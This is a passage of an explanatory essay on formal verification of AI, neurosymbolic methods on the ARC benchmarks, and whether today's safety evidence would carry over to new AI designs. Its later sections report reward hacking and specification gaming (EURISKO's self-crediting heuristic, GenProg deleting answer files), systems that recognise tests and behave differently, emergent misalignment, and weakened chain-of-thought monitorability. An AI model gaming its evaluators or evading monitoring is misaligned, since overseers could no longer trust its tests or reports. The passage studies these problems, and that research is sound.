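1. If the level is below 50 cm, the pump is on and the level rises by 2 to 6 cm. The next reading is at least 22 cm and less than 56 cm.
2. If the level is 50 cm or more, the pump is off and the level falls by 0 to 4 cm. The next reading is between 46 and 80 cm.

The next reading is within the limits in both cases, and so is every reading after it. The proof covers every possible pattern of water use, and it is short enough to count as Level 10.

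Now suppose the tank has a leak that removes another 3 cm a minute. With the taps fully open and the pump off, the tank loses 7 cm a minute, so the level drops from 50 to 43 cm in the first minute. The pump then switches on but adds only 6 cm a minute, so the level keeps falling by 1 cm a minute and reaches 19 cm after 25 minutes in total. The tank is now unsafe, but every step of the proof is still valid because the proof is about a tank without a leak.

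### Biology and human behaviour

Critics of these proposals object that nobody has a complete set of rules for cells, bodies or minds. Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless might require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) said that meeting Tegmark and Omohundro's requirement for DNA machines would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He does not oppose formal methods, and maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing tool that about a million developers use.

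The framework's defenders reply that a model doesn't have to be complete if it errs on the side of caution. In the tank example, the model could assume that the water might fall by anything from 0 to 6 cm a minute, for any reason. The same controller still passes, because the level never falls while the pump is on, and the proof now covers leaks of up to 2 cm a minute. Dalrymple and colleagues would treat people similarly, by listing a range of things people might do and requiring safety in every case. They also suggest proving narrower specifications, such as that a DNA machine can't make certain pathogens.

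This is a good defence of the narrower specifications, but not of the original demand for DNA that is provably safe for humans, because a machine that refuses to make any pathogen on a list might still make a new one. And if the world model is so cautious that it allows for someone doing anything at all with a chatbot's answer, including harm, the verifier would have to reject almost every useful answer.

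Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that sufficiently accurate models must be possible, because an AI would need to predict the world well to carry out complicated plans against humanity. But the AI could choose a plan whose effects are easy to predict, so its models might not be accurate enough for a verifier, who has to assess all the different things people want the system to do.

### Measurements and time limits

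Even a perfect model needs data about the current state of the world. In 2024, scientists at Google published a map of about a millionth of a human brain, which took up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes). Critics conclude that the measurements needed to predict a person's behavior won't be available soon.

Defenders respond that a guarantee often needs only limits, not exact values. The tank proof works for any starting level between 20 and 80 cm and does not use the actual demand for water. They also recommend a monitor that compares new readings with the model and hands control to a simpler backup system if the readings don't fit it. The original tank model allows a fall of at most 4 cm a minute, so a monitor would detect the 7 cm fall after one minute, 24 minutes before the tank became unsafe.

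The monitor needs a working sensor, though. If the sensor sticks at 60 cm, the controller keeps the pump off while the tank drains. The monitor receives a constant reading of 60 cm, which is what the model predicts when nobody is using the taps.

Dalrymple and colleagues also show how to allow for errors in the model. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a system with a proof of safety for n steps will stay safe in reality with a probability of at least

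(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a million for each minute, the formula guarantees at least 99.86 percent for a day but only about 59 percent for a year. This is a reason to approve a system for short periods, although renewing the approval helps only if someone rechecks the model each time. The proof can't supply the value of ε, which has to come from experience or judgement.

### Matching the proof to the machine

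Another objection is that a proof about a DNA machine applies to its design, and the machine in the laboratory may differ from that design. It could have a manufacturing defect or a hidden modification, and inspecting it thoroughly might require taking it apart. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't even inspect the computer that runs it.

Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that detects tampering and erases its own cryptographic keys, so that an altered device can no longer pass as the original. They would build larger systems from simple devices, each with its own proof. This would help, but they list provable tamper detection and provably valid sensors among the problems for others to solve. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 plan for a British research programme on these methods, still leaves open how to give outsiders good reason to believe that a proof is about the system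 they are using "and not some other system".

### Whether the problem has only moved

Hatfield-Dodds's more general complaint about the framework is that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around". Someone still has to show that the world model matches reality and that the verification is sound. He would rather researchers spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and working out whether it would.

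Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated this. They argue that every method of making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. For example, tests of a self-driving car assume that future roads will resemble the test roads, whether or not anyone states that assumption.

Shifting the problem from checking an AI to checking its world model is worthwhile if the world model is easier to check. The tank model consists of a few numbers, and an engineer who reads it knows to look for leaks. But one of the framework's own examples is a medical AI with a world model of the human body, which could easily be harder to check than the AI's advice.

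Hatfield-Dodds also notes that even a small language model has a few billion weights, far too many for today's verification tools. Proofs that treat the weights as exact real numbers don't solve the problem, because computers round them. The framework can avoid analysing the weights by checking each action the network proposes. Tegmark and Omohundro would avoid it by replacing the network with code, but Hatfield-Dodds doubts that code can match machine learning on the tasks it does best.

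### Who could audit a world model

A proof can be valid even if nobody can read the world model behind it, but people need to read the model to judge whether the proof applies to the real world. The alternative is to test the model's predictions, as at Level 2, but this brings back the weakness of testing, which the framework was meant to overcome.

Dalrymple and colleagues would prefer an interpretable model, and they suggest that language models could write it as readable programs. They accept that interpretability may conflict with accuracy. They note that a highly accurate model of human behaviour would itself be an artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI with roughly human abilities in all areas. It would be as hard to interpret as the system it was supposed to check.

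As with Cyc, size is a problem even when every line is clear. A large team could divide the reading but still overlook a missing statement, like the one behind Cyc's mistake about the melted statue. The tank's leak is also an omission, so auditors have to understand tanks as well as the notation.

The best candidates are therefore systems that people designed, such as computer chips and parts of a power grid, because engineers know what the components do and how they usually fail. Nobody has comparable knowledge of a whole economy or of how millions of people will respond to a chatbot.

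Ammann's plan includes tools to help people audit specifications and assumptions by pointing out hidden assumptions, unusual cases and counterexamples. The tools are meant to let a small team oversee a much larger number of AI agents, but if an AI chooses which assumptions people see, they have to trust its choice. Ammann acknowledges that the benefit of using AI agents depends on how reliable and well aligned they are.

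### What Safeguarded AI has delivered

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding the largest test of these ideas described here, the £59 million programme that Ammann directs. It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the framework's lead author, and is due to end in late 2027. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI workflow that would let powerful systems act only with mathematical safety guarantees, and to demonstrate it in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. Dalrymple and his colleagues hoped successful demonstrations would persuade governments to require gatekeepers for powerful AI.

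ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains why the agency abandoned an £18 million project to develop specialised machine learning for the gatekeeper. General-purpose models had improved faster than Dalrymple expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the money to an open-source toolkit for writing and checking formal models.

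The agency later dropped the second phase of its work on physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous dual-use AI might not become openly available. Ammann also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims mainly to make society more resilient by using AI to produce verified software and hardware.

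ARIA's programme has so far produced mostly groundwork. ARIA lists 22 teams working on the underlying theory, who are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and proofs. Another team interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and identified promising uses for AI. ARIA does not report any deployed AI system with the kind of guarantee that the original plan described.

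In September 2026, ARIA opened a rolling call for teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group will attack each finished system. The agency had not yet announced the winners of an earlier cybersecurity call. This narrower goal has good precedent. Ammann notes that seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks in an American military programme that included tests on a helicopter.

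Private companies have chosen similar targets. Fonseca reports in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that Harmonic's AI agent Aristotle fixed bugs in a library for arithmetic on very large numbers and proved that a faster version was equivalent to the original. Another company, SF-Tensor, is formalising a language for Nvidia's graphics chips so that it can prove that programs for those chips are correct. AI systems run on such chips, so these proofs could establish that a neural network's arithmetic is right. Proving that its answers are safe would still require a specification of "safe" and a model of what people do with the answers.

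## Whether symbolic methods are displacing deep learning, 2019–2026

Tegmark and Omohundro want developers to replace neural networks with code for safety. Developers would have a stronger reason to do so if symbolic methods also worked better. Some researchers think that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution, will need symbolic parts. The ARC puzzles are a good test of this view because one of its best-known supporters, François Chollet, designed them in 2019 to require working out a new rule from a few examples.

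### The arguments on each side

Chollet argues that deep learning needs too much data because it adjusts a huge number of weights until they fit. A short program that explains three examples is more likely to be right about the fourth. In January 2025 he announced Ndea, a company that would combine deep learning with program synthesis. According to The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI*, Ndea's team considers the two equally crucial and compares program synthesis today with deep learning in 2012.

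In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus (2025) argues that neural networks learn well but generalise badly, and that the reverse is true of symbolic systems. For example, anyone who has the equation y = 3x + 2 can calculate y for any x, but a network trained on small values of x may go wrong on large ones.

The best-known argument against symbolic methods is *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. Sutton argues that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision repeatedly built their own knowledge of the subject into their systems. This helped at first, but general methods that used more computing power eventually worked better. Cyc fits his argument well. But Sutton counts search, along with learning, among these general methods, so his argument doesn't count against having a computer search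 for programs.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told *Communications of the ACM* in 2022 that networks "absolutely" do not need a built-in mechanism for manipulating symbols. He said people have patterns of activity in their neurons, not discrete symbols. The usual training algorithm also needs a gradient for every part of a system, and DeepProbLog meets this requirement by making its logic probabilistic. LeCun does want networks to reason, and didn't mind if others called that neurosymbolic.

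LeCun has since argued that language models alone will not lead to human-level AI. Marcus treats this as a late conversion to his own position, but people can doubt language models and still want to replace them with a different kind of neural network.

### One puzzle and a program for it

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and asks for the missing "after" grid in a new pair. Here is an invented one, with numbers for colours and 0 for an empty cell:

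```
Example 1             Example 2             Test
2 0 0 0    2 2 2 2    0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0    6 0 5 0    ? ? ? ?
0 0 0 0 →  0 0 0 0    4 0 0 5 →  4 4 4 5    0 0 0 0 →  ? ? ? ?
3 0 5 0    3 3 5 0    0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0    7 0 0 0    ? ? ? ?
```

Each colour on the left spreads to the right until it meets a 5, which acts as a wall. The top row of the answer is therefore 6 6 5 0 and the bottom row is 7 7 7 7. A program can state the rule exactly:

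```
def solve(grid):
    for row in grid:
        for i in range(1, len(row)):
            if row[i] == 0 and row[i-1] != 5:
                row[i] = row[i-1]
    return grid
```

Without the condition about 5, the program would be shorter and still fit Example 2, but it would fail on Example 1 by turning the last cell of the bottom row into a 5.

Each ARC puzzle has a different rule, so nobody can program the rules in advance, and a handful of examples gives a neural network very little data to learn from. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that ARC tests a very specific kind of problem, because each puzzle has one correct answer and the solver has to find the simplest rule that produces it. That makes ARC a poor measure of general intelligence. But ARC should suit program synthesis unusually well, so a win by other methods would be more telling.

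### Three ways of solving the grids

The first successful method was program search over hand-written operations. A person writes a set of operations, such as mirroring a shape or extending a line, and the computer tries combinations until one reproduces all the examples. This method won the first public ARC contest in 2020 with a score of about 20 percent. Its weakness is that the number of combinations grows rapidly with the length of the program. With 100 operations, there are a million sequences of three and ten billion of five.

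*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) shows that the method can still solve some puzzles. Its program, AlexNot, has no neural part. It evolves programs that compress the examples as much as possible, using hand-written pattern detectors to guide the search. Case and Danger report a score of 13.33 percent on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, the harder 2025 edition, whose puzzles usually combine several rules. Each puzzle took 30 seconds of processor time and cost a few thousandths of a cent. They measured the score themselves, on puzzles that anyone can study in advance.

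In test-time training, a network continues to train on the examples in the puzzles it has to solve. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer trained from scratch on all the puzzles together, with the test answers hidden. It learns a separate list of numbers for each puzzle, which lets it tell the rules apart while sharing what they have in common. Vakde reports scores of 44 percent on the original ARC puzzles and 7 percent on ARC-AGI-2. No part of the system is symbolic, and nobody can read the rule it has learned for a puzzle.

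A neural system, NVARC, also won the 2025 contest, which limited teams' computing power. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that it scored 24.03 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger combined NVARC with AlexNot and scored 31.53 percent on the contest's leaderboard. The two scores may come from different sets of hidden puzzles, but the increase suggests that AlexNot solves some puzzles that NVARC misses.

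A language model can also write a program like `solve`, run it on the examples and revise it when the output is wrong. If the program left out the condition about 5, running it on Example 1 would show exactly which cell was wrong. According to the survey, the leading systems of 2025 relied on this kind of loop of proposing, checking and refining, though not all of them wrote programs.

The best scores by large commercial models on ARC-AGI-2 then rose from 3.0 percent in May 2025 to 92.5 percent in July 2026, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. These models don't have to meet the contest's limits.

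### Rodionov's comparison on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, rules and goal. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions it needs compared with people. The best language model at launch scored 0.50 percent.

These games seemed to call for a symbolic model of the world. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) had a language model write one for each game, as a Python program that predicts what every action will do. A checker replayed the recorded moves through the program and compared the predicted results with the actual ones. The language model then used the program to plan its moves. With GPT-5.5, this system scored 58.12 percent on the 25 public games.

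Rodionov then tested whether the Python model was responsible. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* compares four versions of a simpler agent. One only had to describe the game in words. The other three added, in turn, a Python model, repeated requests to simplify that model, and a fixed format with the replay checker.

| Language model and effort | Words only | + Python model | + simplification | + checker |
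|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

The full version always scored highest, but using a better language model usually made a bigger difference. Requiring a Python model without the other additions lowered the score in three of the four rows. In a later test with GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum effort, the full version scored 98.8, compared with 96.0 for the words-only version, but used more than three times as many price-weighted tokens.

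These results have several limitations. All four agents could run Python at any time, so the experiment measures the value of *maintaining* a program, not of being able to run code. Each agent played each game only once per setting, and the version with the checker scored 4.8 on one game in one setting and 100 on the same game in another. The games were also public before GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out, so they may have been in the models' training data.

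The most encouraging result for legibility is that asking the agent for simpler code raised its score in three of four settings. The requests told it to replace special cases with shared rules, which should also make the code easier for people to read. But anyone who cares only about finishing the games can save most of the cost by omitting the Python model, which leaves no complete program to read.

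### What GPT-6 Astra wrote down

On September 3, 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's new model on games that are not public. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, and 99.9 percent with one that uses OpenAI's own memory features. Some coverage compared the higher figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 percent because, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Sol's score also came from the standard harness.

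In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. Astra invented a compact notation for these notes, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which recorded a plan for moving two coloured mechanisms in one game. The notes are symbolic in form, but the network wrote, read and acted on them itself, without an interpreter to run them.

In a separate test, Astra could run code. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, others for combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against the game. ARC Prize does not give a score for this test, so the test can't show how much the programs helped.

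The 99.9 percent result is less encouraging for legibility, because Astra did much better with a memory that even ARC Prize could not read than with notes that anyone could read. Two OpenAI features provided that memory by preserving the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensing long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a large gain from them with GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests did not measure the two features separately, so the hidden reasoning may account for only part of the gain.

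The systems divide the work as follows:

| System | Test and score | Neural part | Symbolic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot, 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 public, 13.33% | none | the search and the programs it finds |
| NVARC, 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 contest, 24.03% | the whole solver | none |
| Rodionov's first agent, May 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 public, 58.12% | the language model that writes and revises the code | the Python model, planner and checker |
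| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 standard, 62.7% | the whole player | written notes that no program runs |

### Whether code tools vindicate Marcus

Marcus claims that the industry has already conceded his point. Since 2023, OpenAI has let its models call a Python interpreter, a purely symbolic system, and they do better on many problems when they use it. He quotes Chollet, who wrote that a language model with a code interpreter is "obviously" neurosymbolic. Such a system is neurosymbolic by the definitions that d'Avila Garcez and Chaudhuri use.

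But a definition can't settle what future systems will need. Luís Lamb, who has worked on neurosymbolic AI since before the deep-learning boom, complained in the *Communications of the ACM* article that the dispute is often "too much focused on the terminology". To be more than a definition, the claim has to include a prediction that could turn out false, such as that networks without symbolic tools will stay behind those with them, however much they improve.

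Marcus's evidence for this comes from experiments without tools. Researchers at Apple found that language models failed at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving rings between pegs, when it had eight rings and they could not use code. Another group got much better results by letting models write a program. This shows that tools help, but the failure without them may reflect a limit on long calculations rather than on understanding the rule. The eight-ring solution takes at least 255 moves, and a person without pencil and paper might also lose track.

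Astra learned the rules of unfamiliar games without running any code, so its score of 62.7 percent is evidence against the prediction. A better test would give one model the same unseen games with and without an interpreter, and repeat the comparison as models improve. If the gap between the two scores stayed large, Marcus would have a strong case.

It also matters where the knowledge comes from. Marcus recalls that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, dismissed hybrids in 2018 because recent progress had come from data and "not from people putting programs inside". A Python interpreter is such a program, so Hinton's dismissal was too sweeping. But the interpreter contains nothing about mazes or guards. The model learned from data how to write the programs it needs, as Sutton would expect. The success of code tools refutes the view that symbols are useless, but it doesn't show that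 AI needs a symbolic core.

### Ndea's unpublished alternative

Ndea has a more radical goal than adding tools to language models. According to Summify's machine-written summary of an interview with Chollet, a method called "symbolic descent" would replace gradient descent, which trains neural networks by adjusting their weights. Symbolic descent would instead look for the most concise symbolic model that explains the data. Chollet distinguishes this from code generation and coding agents, so the success of those agents is not evidence that his method works.

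Ndea has published its aims and given interviews, but apparently no research paper or benchmark score. The company is less than two years old, so this is at most weak evidence against the idea. Still, outsiders have nothing to test from the main commercial attempt to replace deep learning with program synthesis, a problem Cyc's critics also had.

### The arrangement that is ahead

As of late 2026, the evidence clearly favours the arrangement, among the four, in which a neural model produces a symbolic output. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve, AlphaProof and the coding agents all work this way. Systems like DeepProbLog, which join neural perception to a fixed symbolic reasoner, remain small, and translation between networks and programs is still used mainly as a research tool. Program search without a neural part costs very little to run, but AlexNot scores far below the leading language models.

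This is strong evidence that symbolic methods are not displacing deep learning, because every leading system relies mainly on a neural network. The evidence that what the network produces has to be symbolic is much weaker. Rodionov's agents did nearly as well with a description in words, and Astra did best with a memory that nobody outside OpenAI could inspect. Symbolic products should also do unusually well on ARC-AGI-3, since its games follow fixed rules that a short program can capture completely. Few problems outside games are like that, so developers who want a readable program from their AI will often have to ask for one and pay the extra cost.

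## How much of today's safety evidence would still apply

Since the leading systems still rely mainly on neural networks, much of what researchers know about the safety of these networks should remain useful. But some of it could stop applying if developers moved to a system that searches for programs, or changed how their networks reason. Whether a finding still applies depends on what it concerns, which may be the objective a system optimises, the process that selects the system, or its training data, internal representations, written reasoning, or observed capabilities and behaviour.

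### EURISKO's self-crediting rule

Findings about objectives should carry over best, because any system that learns by improving a score can exploit flaws in that score. Lenat's program EURISKO did this in the early 1980s without a neural network. It invented heuristics, or rules of thumb, and gave each one a score of up to 1,000 based on how useful it had been.

Lenat (1983), in *Nature of Heuristics III*, describes H59, a symbolic heuristic in EURISKO, a program he had written himself. H59's worth quickly reached 999, and at first Lenat could not tell why by reading the rule. Only by monitoring it closely did he find that whenever EURISKO made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

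This kind of cheating was hard to prevent because the heuristics had access to all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. He eventually put a small part of the code where the heuristics could not change it. AlphaEvolve's developers likewise keep the evaluator where the program cannot change it. Lenat also recalled finding EURISKO idle some mornings. It had changed its own rules so that avoiding errors counted as much as making discoveries, and it could avoid errors by doing nothing.

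The same ability helped when Lenat wanted loopholes. In 1981 he used EURISKO to design a fleet for a tournament of *Traveller*, a science-fiction war game. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed a crew of 99 and gave them 101, so the first hit still left enough people. The fleet won, the organisers changed the rules, and EURISKO found new loopholes for 1982. Lenat claimed about 60 percent of the credit for the 1981 victory because he had removed bad heuristics every morning, but he credited the program with finding the loopholes.

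### Empty lists and deleted files

In digital evolution, a computer copies programs or simulated creatures with random changes and keeps those that do best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand stories from researchers who got unexpected results. Several concern GenProg, a tool that repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to them until they pass a set of tests.

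In one experiment, GenProg had to repair a sorting program, and the tests checked only whether the output was in order. It made the program always return an empty list. An incomplete formal specification can have the same gap. In another experiment, the tests compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, after which it and all its competitors got perfect scores. When researchers limited the processor time a program could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because sleeping uses no processor time.

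Some of the other stories involve neural networks. Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures with small networks for brains and scored them on their average speed over ten seconds. He hoped they would learn to walk, but they grew tall and fell over. GenProg's programs had no neural networks, so the networks can't be the cause of the problem.

The collection can't show how often this happens, because its organisers chose the best stories from 90 submissions. But mathematicians were still finding exploits in their AlphaEvolve experiments in 2026, more than 40 years after H59. EURISKO's heuristics, GenProg's random edits and AlphaEvolve's language model have little in common except that each worked towards a score. A developer should therefore expect exploits from any new kind of program search. The fixes carry over less well, since protecting the answer files doesn't stop a program from passing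 a test that accepts empty lists.

### Organisms that played dead

The selection process determines how candidates are tested and which survive. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Charles Ofria tried to stop small self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. After every mutation, he paused the system, measured the mutant's speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

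Copying speeds stayed constant at first and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always used the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to recognise them and stop copying themselves until the test was over.

He then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment, but this only slowed the organisms down. They began doing the tasks that sped up their copying at random. Suppose an organism does such a task with probability p. It passes the test if it happens not to do the task there, which has a probability of 1 − p, and benefits if it does the task afterwards. The chance of both is

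p(1 − p)

This is zero for an organism that always or never does the task, and it peaks at 25 percent when p is one half. Ofria solved the problem by tracking how fast each family line copied itself in the normal environment and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect in Anthropic's Claude models. During safety tests, the models' internal activity sometimes contained patterns associated with words such as "fake" and "fictional", and removing these patterns could bring out harmful behaviour that the test had otherwise missed. It isn't clear that selection produced this effect, as it did in Ofria's organisms, but both cases show that a system that does well on a test may behave differently outside it.

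The warning applies to any system that can detect a difference between testing and use and respond to it. A reviewer can often tell whether a small program can do this. The packing program c12 receives only an item's size and the free space in each bin, so it could recognise a test only from unusual sizes. An agent that reads files and messages has far more clues. The malign-prior argument is about the extreme case, a program that predicts perfectly until one important decision, but nobody has observed one.

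### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) found that training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general. They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. They then asked it a set of questions unrelated to code. The model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o never did. The effect disappeared when the training examples kept the same flawed code but had the user explain that it was for a computer security class, so the code alone can't have caused the change.

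*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) looks for the causes of emergent misalignment in the training process, the original model and the data. Changing the training schedule didn't produce a model that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved clearly better outside it. The original model's internal activity on a test question helped predict how well aligned its answer would be after the narrow training. That training also shifted the model's activity in similar directions on the training examples and on unrelated questions.

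These results suggest that the effect depends on a network that has already learned a great deal and represents different subjects in overlapping ways. A program search that learns from flawed packing examples may produce a flawed packing program, but that program has no views about humanity to corrupt. The finding still applies to a language model that writes programs. If a company trained such a model on insecure code, the damage might spread beyond that kind of code.

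A symbolic learner could have a similar problem for a different reason. If DreamCoder learned a library routine from bad examples of one task, the routine could cause errors in many later programs. People could at least find every program that calls the routine, which they can't do for a disposition spread across a network's weights.

Accidental patterns in data can mislead any kind of learner. In another experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, evolving networks had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The researchers had always alternated the two, so the best networks ignored the objects and did the opposite of whatever had last been right. A search for short programs would probably find the same trick, because "do the opposite of last time" is shorter than any rule for recognizing food and poison.

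### What would remain of Claude's workspace

Evidence about internal representations is the most closely tied to a particular design. Gurnee and colleagues looked for the concepts that a language model is ready to put into words, even if it doesn't mention them. Their method, the Jacobian lens, has three steps:

1. Choose a layer and take h, the list of numbers in the residual stream at one position in the text.
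2. Calculate how a small change in h would alter the final layer's numbers at that position and all later ones. The average of these effects over many positions in 1,000 texts is a table of numbers, J.
3. Multiply h by J and pass the result through the model's normal output stage, which turns it into a ranked list of words.

For example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. Just before Claude answered, "Soccer" ranked highly on the list. When they replaced the pattern for soccer with the pattern for rugby, Claude answered "Rugby".

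They then split the model's representation of each concept into a combination of up to 16 of these word patterns and a remainder. The combination accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the representation's variance. But when they swapped it for another concept's, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped the remainder. Anthropic reports that when researchers stopped Claude from using these word patterns, it still interacted normally but "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". Gurnee and colleagues compare the patterns to the global workspace, which in one neuroscience theory holds information that many parts of the brain can use at once.

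Very little of this would apply directly to a system that isn't a transformer. The table J is specific to one layer of one model, so researchers have to recalculate it even for another transformer. They found that the lists made little sense in roughly the first third of the layers and mostly showed the next word in the last few. A design without a fixed stack of layers would have no obvious equivalent of these stages.

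The method itself could work on other neural networks, because it needs only internal numbers that affect the output gradually as they change. It would fail on most ordinary code. If a program tests whether a gap is below 20, for example, a small change to the gap has no effect on the decision unless it crosses that threshold. An inspector could still change one value and rerun the program to see what happens, which is the same experiment as replacing soccer with rugby.

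The idea of a workspace might apply more broadly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that learning systems may develop one because it is useful. However, they mainly studied large, fully trained Claude models and leave open how the workspace depends on size and architecture. They also suspect that words are so important in Claude's workspace because Claude has to act by producing words. If so, a network trained only to write proofs might organise its workspace around proof commands instead, but nobody has tested this.

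The lens could already help people who rely on AI-written programs. In a model trained to write malicious code, it showed the words "secretly" and "trick", which could warn users about a model whose code looks harmless. But the researchers caution that a well-practised behaviour may bypass the workspace, so the code isn't proven safe if the lens shows no alarming words.

### Reasoning in words

Many language models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, states that Astra was less monitorable than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The finding came largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, and Astra was better aligned than Sol in the company's other tests. Even so, the evidence that monitoring worked on one model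 did not fully apply to the same company's next model.

Changes in architecture could make this worse. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times, so they can do more of their reasoning before writing anything. Several safety experts were alarmed because they feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer follow any of a model's reasoning. They were not necessarily alarmed by Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Astra's developer to help set an industry standard for monitorability.

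Evidence from chains of thought applies to a successor only if the successor also reasons in words and those words affect what it does. A program search without a language model leaves an exact record of the candidates it tried and their scores, but the record contains no reasons. Lenat could see from H59's score of 999 that the heuristic was doing well, but he still had to find out why.

### Scores and behaviour records

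Capability results carry over least, because they describe one system with one set of tools. OpenAI reports that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Anyone who builds a different system has to test its abilities from the beginning. They can reuse many of the tests, as well as the analysis of what an attacker could do with such abilities, since neither depends on how the system works internally.

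The same model can perform very differently with different software around it, as Astra did on ARC-AGI-3. A developer who gives a language model a program-synthesis tool should therefore repeat the tests for dangerous abilities.

Records of good behaviour have the same limitation. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, and Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is encouraging evidence about Astra on similar tasks. But even with no flags, the usual statistical rule would show only that the true rate was probably below 3 in 54,000, or one in 18,000. That limit would not apply to another system, or to Astra on very different work.

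### Three possible successors

Suppose a delivery company wants software to plan its routes. It could have a language model write a planning program, then deploy only the program. It could employ an AI agent that plans routes every day and keeps rewriting its own code. Or it could use a program search with no neural part, like GenProg or AlexNot. Today's evidence would apply to these as follows:

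| Evidence about | Neural producer, program deployed alone | Neural producer that keeps acting | Learner with no neural part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Yes. The program may exploit the evaluator that chose it. | Yes. The agent can also find flaws in new goals as it works. | Yes. EURISKO and GenProg both exploited their scores. |
| Selection | Partly. The program has to be able to tell tests from real use. | Yes. The agent has many clues that it is being tested. | Yes, if its programs can tell tests from real use. |
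| Training data | Indirectly. Bad training could lead the producer to write flawed code. | Yes. Narrow training could change its behaviour in general. | Partly. It can learn accidental patterns, but it has no pretrained network in which bad behaviour could spread. |
| Internal representations | Only for inspecting the producer. The program has different internals. | Yes for a similar network, after new measurements. | No. Methods that need gradual effects don't work on most code. |
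| Written reasoning | Only as a clue to what the producer intended. | Yes, while it reasons in words that affect its actions. | No. It leaves a record of the search instead. |
| Capability and behaviour | No. The producer's results don't measure the program. | Partly. New tools or memory can change the results. | No. Its abilities need their own tests. |

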